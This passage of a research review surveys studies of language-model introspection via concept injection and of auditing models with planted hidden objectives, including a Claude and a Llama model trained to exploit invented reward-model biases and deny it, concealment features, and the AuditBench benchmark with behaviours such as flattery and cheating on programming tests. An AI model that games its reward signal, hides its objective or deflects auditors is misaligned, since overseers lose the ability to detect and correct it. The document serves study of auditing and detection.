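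| Result | 0% | Up to 31.7% detection and 12.9% correct naming |

The choice of layer explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. The forum replication used layer 84 because it is two-thirds of the way through Llama, like the best layer in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, less than a quarter of the way through. In their tests, the detection rate was only 4.3% at layer 70, and the model named the concept correctly only 0.7% of the time at layer 80. If the true success rate were 0.7% in every trial, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The two studies therefore barely conflict on the later layers, and the forum replication did not test the early ones.

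The small number of trials per setting also matters. The 400 trials covered two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt, so each combination had only 20. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A true success rate of 14% at one of these settings would therefore be compatible with zero successes. A rate of 20%, like Claude's, would not, because it would produce 20 straight failures only about 1% of the time. Pooling all 400 trials lowers the upper limit from 14% to 0.7%, but this assumes that every setting has the same rate, which is unlikely because Claude's success depended heavily on injection strength. At low strengths, Llama's answers were coherent but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths they mentioned it but were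 nonsense.

Even with more trials, testing only "love" and text in all capitals could have missed an ability to notice other concepts, because detection rates can vary widely by concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates in Gemma 3 27B of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments". If a model never notices half of all concepts, two chosen at random will both be undetectable a quarter of the time.

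The scoring also makes the positive result look better than Lindsey's rules would. Lederman and Mahowald calculated their rates only from coherent answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are garbled, and 12 of the other 40 report an injection. Their method gives a detection rate of 30%, while counting every trial gives 12%. They also told the grading model to be very lenient about naming, so that "cold" would count as a correct answer for "snow". The 12.9% is therefore not comparable with Claude's 20%.

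The forum replication used FP8 weights, which are less precise than the originals, to fit the model on rented hardware. Its author suggests the lower precision could have disrupted the activations, but nobody has tested this explanation.

The author tentatively concluded that this kind of introspection comes from Anthropic's own training methods. The layer 30 results greatly weaken that conclusion, but they don't show that Llama meets all four conditions. Someone could test this by applying the forum replication's strict scoring at layer 30 with a few hundred concepts.

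### How much the prompt matters

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the timing of the injection. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed the first exchange of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model couldn't react to an ongoing injection. They also wrote the model's first reply themselves, so it couldn't infer the concept from its own steered text. They then measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

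| Background document in the prompt | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Document about introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how a language model can use its earlier internal states, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Filler text of the same length had little effect. But the document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Testing a model with one prompt can therefore show very little about what it can detect.

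Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into word probabilities, to measure the probability of "yes" inside the model. After an injection, it came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of Qwen's 64, then dropped sharply before the output. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in Llama 405B and Qwen3 235B. A model may therefore answer "no" even when a signal of the injection was present a few layers earlier.

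However, Qwen didn't seem to know what kind of change it was detecting. When the researchers falsely told it they had fine-tuned its weights, it did about as well as when they correctly described the injection. It often did better when they just asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient. That question is also easier to answer without introspection, because an injection makes a concept more salient.

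### Carriers and gates in Gemma

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind detection in Gemma 3 27B, using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. They describe two groups of features. Gate features push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Evidence carriers respond to injected vectors and reduce the gate features' activity. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones.

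To test the gates, the researchers injected concepts but set the most important gate features back to their normal values. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, and Gemma falsely reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the carriers made the main gate more active, as expected, but removing the top-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gates than for any particular carrier.

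The ability to notice injected concepts seems to depend on how developers train the chat model. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with public copies from each training stage. OLMo still gave many false positives after learning to imitate example answers. The false positives almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

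The researchers ran DPO themselves to check, and the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false positive rate. When they shuffled which answer in each pair was labeled as better, the gap was only 0.6 points. No single subject in the training data was necessary, so the model apparently doesn't need examples about introspection.

Chat training may also make models deny injections that they detect. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses requests. Macar and colleagues ablated this direction in Gemma and repeated the test with weaker injections:

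| | Normal Gemma | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detects an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detects it and names the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positives | 0% | 7.3% |

False positives rose much less than detection, so Gemma did not simply start saying "yes" to everything. Four other open models showed similar results. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, and the work was connected to Anthropic's fellowship programme.

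### Is it only a habit of saying yes?

An injection can also make a model say "yes" regardless of the question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the boost to "yes" on the question about the injection correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.999) with the boost on a factual question whose answer is "no". On that evidence, yes-or-no questions can't show whether small models detect injections.

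Larger models do better on plain factual questions but still have the problem. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the injection prompt but asked absurd questions instead. With a concept injected at layer 30, Qwen3 235B said in 29% of coherent answers that it could feel hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At those settings, it reported real injections more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, about which it had no evidence, as to report an injection into itself. Some of the reported detection therefore comes from a bias towards answering "yes" to this kind of question.

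One way to avoid the bias is to ask the model where the injection happened. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with the affected word's label or "none".

| Model | Correct word, with injection | Correct "none", without injection |
|---|---|---|
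| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

A random choice among the ten words would be right 10% of the time, and a bias towards "yes" wouldn't help a model choose the right one. Accuracy was below 10% when Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same length, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result either. But they had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the table shows what these models can do in favourable conditions.

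Macar and colleagues found different evidence against a simple bias. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, that Gemma usually detects, and injected the difference A − B and then B − A. If detection depended on a single direction that means "yes", Gemma should detect at most one of the two. It detected both for 23.3% of the pairs.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the clearest null result, from tests of eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered residual stream directions, attention heads or SAE features while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUC of 0.5007, no better than guessing. Linear probes on the same activations detected the change with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in two of the models, so the activations contained information that the models did not report.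 A model trained on the task detected the change almost perfectly.

Zou and colleagues got positive results from models of similar size, probably because they chose the layer, strength and concepts to make detection as easy as possible. Small models evidently can detect some injections but lack a general ability to detect changes to their activations.

### Why the wrong answer is usually "apple"

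Models often report an injected thought but name the wrong concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, Qwen3 235B named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as "sea" for "ocean", but the lenient grading counted such answers as correct, which removed many of them from the sample of wrong answers.

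"Apple" seems to be close to a default word for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when asked to name a word with nothing injected. Llama has no such default, so its bias toward "apple" is harder to explain.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They attribute correct names to steering, in which the injected vector keeps pushing the model towards the concept as it writes, until it eventually produces the word.

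The timing of Qwen's answers fits this account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, detection hardly changed. Qwen mentioned the concept much less often, but only when the injection was at layer 50 or later. At layers 20 to 40, mentions did not fall significantly, so continued steering can't explain all the correct answers.

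Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have better evidence that a model retains the concept itself. After the injection ended, they gave their smaller Qwen model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and read its choice from one of the model's last layers. With the most favourable prompt, it picked "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never picked "cats" or "bread". Because the answer was a number, a simple tendency to say the injected word can't explain the correct choices.

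Lederman and Mahowald object that information about the concept could persist without the model recognising it as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation in a revised version of their paper.

### Detecting an injection or detecting something odd

In the original experiment, every trial was either normal or contained an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could therefore succeed by noticing anything unusual, without distinguishing its internal states from the text it reads. They added "gaslight" trials, in which they changed only the prompt, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

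When Gemma 3 27B had only two possible answers, an injection or nothing, it reported an injection on 10.9% of real injection trials, 48.5% of gaslight trials and no normal trials. This comparison is a little unfair, because neither answer correctly describes the manipulated prompt in a gaslight trial. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer. The table gives Llama 3.1 70B's results with one of the two wordings they tried.

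| What the researchers did | Llama answered "nothing" | Llama answered "injection" | Llama answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Changed only the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama can't reliably tell real injections from changed prompts. When a concept was injected, it attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as it answered correctly. But it reported an injection more than twice as often for real injections as for changed prompts, so its answers depended partly on the kind of intervention. With the other wording, it performed near chance.

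The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, while Claude detected them best two-thirds of the way through its layers. Changing a model's activations that early is probably similar to changing the words it reads. Singh and colleagues also tested later layers but got worse results.

Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is that even getting every trial right wouldn't show that a model represents anything about its own state. A program could detect injections accurately just by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is longer than a certain limit. They therefore want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's ordinary processing. They don't claim that models lack one, and they acknowledge that they have no direct test for it.

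Defenders of the word "introspection" mostly reply that this requirement is too strict. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly is internal, causes the report and is not simply translated into the answer. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models with people, who often make up explanations for their own mental processes, according to a 1977 theory by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. On that view, a model that detects an anomaly and then makes up an answer could still be introspecting.

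Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, which they say could be called "intervention reporting", and don't claim that models monitor their own thoughts. Macar and colleagues answer more directly, describing a mechanism with at least one step between the injected vector and the word "yes". But a gate that closes when it receives unusual input could also be a more complicated version of the length detector.

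Lederman and Mahowald have withdrawn one argument for a stronger reading, that Qwen has direct access to its own state. In an earlier version of their paper, they based this argument on Qwen's detection rate being higher for itself than for another model. But the prompt about the other model was longer, and when they made the prompt about Qwen equally long, its detection rate at early layers fell too.

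### Detection, naming and introspection

As with the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these verdicts apply to language models in general and not to Claude itself.

The claim that some models can sometimes detect an injected concept is "confirmed". Several independent groups found this in open models, and the tests that asked models to locate the injection rule out a bias towards answering "yes". The null results are compatible with this claim, though they are evidence that not every model can do it.

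The claim that models can identify the injected concept is "qualified". Open models name the concept more often than they would by chance, but some of their correct answers occur because the injection is still steering their output. Their wrong answers suggest that a model often detects an injection without being able to tell which concept was injected.

The claim that this is introspection is also "qualified". The tests on open models support accuracy and internality for detection, at least in some settings. They support grounding because the researchers caused the changes that the models reported. But models often can't distinguish an injection from a manipulated prompt, and metacognitive representation has not been tested.

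## Rebuilding a model with a hidden objective

Concept injection is a good test because the researchers know which concept they added. Similarly, they can build a "model organism", a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and check whether a tool finds that behaviour. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer, so a convincing but wrong explanation can easily go unnoticed.

In 2025 Anthropic made a model organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The model is closed, but nine months later some of the same researchers released an open-weight version built on Llama 3.3 70B.

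### Training Claude to please flawed reward models

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate people's ratings and then scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to make a Claude model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

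They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and penalising advice to see a doctor. They first trained Claude on AI-written documents that present these biases as the findings of a fictional University of Oxford study. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a simulated reward model with those biases scored Claude's answers.

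One of the 47 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that such biases affect a model's behaviour. The training also included prompts designed to make Claude confess its objective, so Claude learned to hide it.

The other five biases served as a test of whether Claude had learned a general objective or just 47 habits. Claude had read about these five but never practised them, yet it exploited them more often after the training. It also exploited new biases that it learned about only from a news article in the prompt, and did so more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians. Versions of Claude that had not read the documents showed much less of this behaviour.

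### The blind auditing game

The four teams knew nothing about the hidden objective. Marks and colleagues asked them to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list related behaviours. To win, a team had to trace the habit to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

Three teams had the model's weights and a large sample of its training data. The main part of this sample contained 4.5 million texts, of which roughly 450, or about 1 in 10,000, came from the invented documents. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model through an API.

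| Team | Access | How it found the biases | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviour, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no SAEs | Odd answers, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Did not find them | Over 70 |

Team 1 succeeded because one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features active at the end of it. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on text from the invented documents. This took only 90 minutes, so Marks and colleagues let those who hadn't seen the answer continue as Team 2.

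Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting strange habits, such as ending an answer with a film recommendation. They then listed these habits in a prompt, and the eighth most active feature led them to the same documents.

Team 3 had the weights but never used them to look inside the model. The team wrote the start of a supposedly private note for Claude, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue it hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the documents by searching for a fictional name that happened to recur in them.

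Access to the training data therefore mattered more than access to the weights. All three winning teams solved the game by finding the documents, while Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues think Team 4 could have won in principle, because Claude describes the Oxford study in detail when asked about it directly. Only one team was in Team 4's position, so we can't tell from the game how often outsiders would fail.

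### How much the SAEs helped

Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1 hadn't needed an SAE. They ran a semantic search with the team's sentence as the query, using a small separate model to find texts with a similar meaning. One of the invented documents was the 20th result. This search doesn't use Claude, so the SAE feature may simply have matched one text about AI misbehaviour with another.

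SAEs did better when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, but features for reward-model bias were active on them. Two of these features were also active on more than 90% of the markers that open the assistant's turn in ordinary chats. Those chats don't mention reward models, so the features probably reflect something Claude had learned about itself.

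However, Anthropic had trained these SAEs on the same data it gave the teams, including the invented documents. The SAEs could therefore learn a feature for reward-model bias, and the stored examples for that feature led directly to the documents.

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both important for winning. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.

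Anthropic returned to the game in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. In the new experiments, every interpretability tool was trained on generic text only, and the SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

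In a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while agents with other interpretability tools won less than 3% of the time. Both copies started from the model with the hidden objective, so they had already learned from the documents, even though the tool's training text didn't include those documents.

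An SAE's usefulness in this game thus depended heavily on whether its training text contained the evidence. Developers can include that evidence if they still have the training data, but outsiders usually can't.

### The rebuild on Llama 3.3 70B

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B and released the result along with its training data. Three of the six researchers had worked on the original. They trained Llama in three stages:

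1. They trained it on the same invented documents.
2. They trained it to exploit the biases with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is simpler to run than reinforcement learning.
3. They used DPO again to train it not to confess.

For the second stage, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, four of them under instructions to maximise the reward model's score. A classifier counted the biases each answer exploited, and the researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They held out five biases and removed any examples where these could apply.

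In the third stage, a Claude model questioned Llama over several turns, sometimes writing the start of Llama's reply to encourage a confession. The researchers then paired replies that revealed the objective with replies that hid it, and trained Llama to prefer the ones that hid it.

The rebuilt model exploits both the trained and the held-out biases, as the Claude version does. But when Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it exploited the held-out biases less often than it had before this training stage. They suggest that their filter missed some answers in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't. Imitating those answers would teach Llama to avoid the bias. DPO would not have this effect, because both answers in a pair usually lacked the bias. A detail of the training method can therefore affect whether a model appears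 to have a general objective.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku version | Llama 3.3 70B version |
|---|---|---|
| Training to exploit biases | Example answers, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Training to hide the objective | Part of the reinforcement learning | Separate DPO stage |
| Exploits held-out biases | Yes | Yes |
| Extra exploitation of new biases when attributed to reward models | Rose by 11 percentage points during training | Rose slightly, within the margin of error |
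| Reveals biases when it writes the user's messages | 1.2% (11 of 900) | Almost never (100 samples) |
| Reveals biases when it describes the assistant from outside | 11.4% (57 of 500) | Almost never (100 samples) |
| SAE trained on the invented documents | Yes | No |
| Blind auditing game | Three of four teams won | Not run |

The weak result for new biases matters because Marks and colleagues define an objective as something a model pursues across many settings, including unfamiliar ones. Llama clearly learned to use biases it had read about in training, but there is less evidence that it learned to please reward models in general.

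The two versions also respond differently to indirect questioning. Claude had been trained to keep its objective hidden, and Marks and colleagues had found two ways around that training. In one, the model writes the user's messages as well as its own, and the imaginary user sometimes brings up the biases. In the other, the model continues a passage about "the assistant", such as an unfinished sentence explaining why it keeps adding chocolate to recipes.

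Both methods worked on the rebuilt model until the third stage of training and then almost completely stopped working. The first method may not really do worse on the rebuilt model than on Claude, because a true rate of 1.2% would produce no successes in 100 samples about 30% of the time. For the second method, the gap is far too large to be chance, because Claude's rate of 11.4% would produce about 11 successes in 100 samples. The separate stage of training against confession may have made the rebuilt model better at concealment, but nobody has tested this.

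### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues then looked for the objective using Goodfire's public SAE for ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire had trained the SAE on a public collection of chats, which did not include the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues summed each feature's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their second-stage data, and examined the top 20 features.

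One of these, number 30277, fires where the model exploits a bias, such as when it adds a country's population in parentheses, writes needless decimal places, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. It also fires on passages in the invented documents that describe the biases or mention the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model has linked these different behaviours to what it learned about reward models.

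The feature would have been hard for an auditor to interpret. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Only some of that text concerns machine learning, so the write-up's summary is too narrow when it calls the feature "related to reinforcement learning". An auditor who looked up the feature's usual examples would learn much less than Team 1 did, because the examples for Team 1's feature were the invented documents themselves.

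The evidence is also only correlational. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report steering with the feature or ablating it, so it may have no effect on the behaviour. They also don't report how active the feature is when the original Llama is run on the same biased answers. If it is active there too, it may be responding to out-of-place facts and figures rather than to anything the rebuilt model learned.

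They also already knew the hidden objective when they picked it out. They write that they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team, because they didn't run a game. Later results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it would have, since an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help auditors of the Claude version.

### Features that separate hiding from confessing

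Sheshadri and colleagues left further study of the model to others. James Hoffend, an independent researcher, used the same SAE to compare 3,573 pairs of replies from the third-stage training data. In each pair, one reply hid the objective and the other confessed it. After correcting for the number of features tested, he found 43 features that were more active on the replies that hid the objective.

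A follow-up, Hoffend's *When are concealment features learned*, tracked four features through the three stages of training. Two of them respond to deflection, such as praising the question or giving a stock description of what an AI assistant does. These two features barely distinguished the two kinds of reply after the first two stages, but distinguished them clearly after the third. Hoffend concludes that training against confession taught the model to deflect.

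The replies in each pair also differ in wording. If one discusses reward models and the other thanks the user for an excellent question, a feature for polite praise would separate them even if it had nothing to do with a hidden objective. Ordinary Llama, which has no hidden objective, already showed about half the final difference on the feature for praise. Hoffend acknowledges that the results are correlational, that the statistical test was not the best one for paired data, and that averaging the activations before applying the SAE may have blurred them.

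Hoffend also tested whether the model gives reward models special treatment. The prompts stated a preference, for example for bullet points, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. The model followed the preference in 80.0% of answers for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers, with 750 answers in each group. This agrees with the weak result Sheshadri and colleagues found for new biases.

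But the test may not have been able to detect a difference. It had no comparison group without a stated preference, and its scoring counted any answer with more than three line breaks as using bullet points. Two of the groups scored exactly 600 out of 750, the score they would get if answers always passed for four of the five preferences and never for the fifth.

### Training a second persona to report on the first

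In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to get the rebuilt model to report its own behaviour. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, that stayed off while the model answered a user. They then switched it on and asked the resulting "honest persona" to review the answer and mark it pass or fail. The adapter's training examples covered problems such as flattery and made-up statistics, but none of the 52 biases.

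They tested it on equal numbers of answers that did and didn't exploit a bias, with 1,000 to 2,000 answers per condition.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt model without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Rebuilt model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the persona's 96%, which is the average of two rates, with a baseline of nearly 0% for only one of those rates. Averaged the same way, the baseline is 50%. Ordinary Llama caught almost half of the biased answers just by reading the text, although the paper's introduction describes the exploitation of these biases as invisible to outside observers.

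Ordinary Llama did not get the persona's training as a reviewer, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The persona's written reviews are better evidence that it has access to hidden knowledge, because many refer to the specific biases and some name the fictional Oxford study. The persona also often listed biases when Dietz and colleagues switched it on in an empty conversation.

One version keeps the adapter off while the model reads the conversation, so the persona works from the original model's unaltered activations. Its average was lower, at 84.8% or 87.3% depending on the training data. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and report the best of two to four wordings of the request for a review, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

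Asking the model direct questions works much less well. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked both the rebuilt model and ordinary Llama 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and related training. It found their answers too unreliable for a real audit and suggests that the rebuilt model may be unable to introspect on its objective. The honest persona's reviews and the model's confessions before the third stage of training are evidence against that explanation.

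### An audit nobody has repeated on an open model

The rebuild reproduces the model that was audited, but not the audit itself. The claim that this kind of training gives a model a general hidden objective is "qualified", because Llama exploits the held-out biases but shows little sign of pursuing new ones. Members of the original team ran that test. Hoffend, who had no connection to Anthropic, got a similar but much weaker result.

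The claim that SAEs help auditors find a hidden objective is also "qualified" for the Claude version, where SAEs helped mainly when their training text included the invented documents. All the evidence for that version comes from Anthropic. On the rebuilt model, the claim is "untested" because researchers who already knew the objective found feature 30277 and the 43 concealment features, and Split Personality Training doesn't use SAEs. Dietz also appears to be a co-author of the original paper, so that work counts as connected.

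A blind game on the rebuilt model would now be difficult because its objective, biases and training data are public, and AI auditors may have learned about them in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it didn't know about the original game. A better test would use the same training method with a new, secret set of biases and give some auditors an off-the-shelf SAE. *AuditBench* (2026) has since extended the approach to a larger set of planted behaviours.

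## Scoring interpretability tools on planted behaviours

Testing a tool on one hidden objective is not enough to show whether it works in general. *AuditBench*, which researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme released in early 2026, has 56 models with planted behaviours. Its auditor is an AI agent that can start afresh with each model. The best-scoring tools are ways of questioning the model, and they do much better than SAEs or steering.

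### How AuditBench works

The 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, a model from a fictional company. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

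The researchers trained four versions of the model for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour with either transcripts (3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates answers with the confessions edited out, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions.

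According to the *AuditBench* announcement, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage (KTO) and about 2% after it. For models trained on transcripts, the rate fell from about 9% to about 1%. A second set of models is based on Qwen3. The announcement describes a 32B version, and the revised paper describes a 14B version.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model, change the model's system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation), and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if another model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. Each tool's overall score is an average over 896 investigations, 16 for each model. The baseline is the same agent with no extra tool.

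### Questioning against interpretability

Three of the tools change how the agent questions the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message. With text completion, the model continues text outside any chat. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and returns the results.

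Five tools are white-box, meaning that they use the model's internals:

- Goodfire's public SAE for ordinary Llama 3.3 70B
- the logit lens
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations
- a steering vector for honesty
- a steering vector based on prefills that encourage confession

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
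| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Unscaffolded versions of the same three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Activation oracles and the confession-based steering vector were the best white-box tools, and each beat the baseline on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models. SAEs and the logit lens helped little in any group. In the benchmark's first version, the best white-box tool scored 44% overall, compared with about 37% for the baseline.

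These figures depend heavily on how the researchers trained the models:

| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confession with | Average effect of the white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Within 1 point of zero | About 31% (both transcript groups) |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points | About 31% (both transcript groups) |

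(The 31% is not a published figure. It follows from the tool's overall score and its scores on the other two groups.)

Text completion does so well on the models trained on documents partly because it prompts them to produce more documents. No tool beat the baseline by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the models trained on transcripts and then with KTO.

The five white-box tools barely changed the success rate when averaged over all four groups. But honesty steering lowered it by 13 points, so the other four tools must have raised it by about 3 points on average.

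The SAE result also covers only one way of using an SAE. The agent received a filtered list of the features active on 50 general prompts and could not enter its own text. In the original auditing game, the fastest team found the answer by writing a sentence and looking up the features it activated. A list from general prompts may easily miss a behaviour that appears only in certain situations.

The first version of the benchmark also had an error in its KTO data. About 11% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the model's answer belonged, so some models went on to write the user's next reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The figures in both tables come from the corrected version.

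### From evidence to a correct guess

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent, a problem *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap. To measure what a tool reveals on its own, the researchers gave its output directly to a language model. The model either guessed the behaviour or was told it and judged whether the output was good evidence for it.

One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE output included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is directly relevant. The agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating. The label is much easier to recognise as a clue if you already know the planted behaviour.

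Sometimes the agent did use such a clue. Another model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts without a tool and 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling.

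The gap has other causes. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. A more capable agent than Haiku might avoid some of these mistakes, so the scores partly reflect the agent's ability.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama to have known behaviours, then trained a single set of extra weights that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. With this tool, the agent succeeded on 59% of investigations of the first-version models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On the rebuilt reward-model organism, the tool revealed 16 of the 52 biases, but not the objective behind them. Only the developer could make such a tool for a closed model, because it requires training many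 copies of the model.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested simpler secrets. They trained one kind of model to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed an instruction written in Base64 but would not reveal the instruction. A third answered as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it. The auditor was a small language model that guessed the secret from one exchange and one tool's output.

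On ordinary prompts, information from the logit lens and SAEs significantly improved the guesses in most cases. The same kind of information from the original model generally didn't help, so the tools were detecting something the training had added. Lists of words were more useful than descriptions of SAE features.

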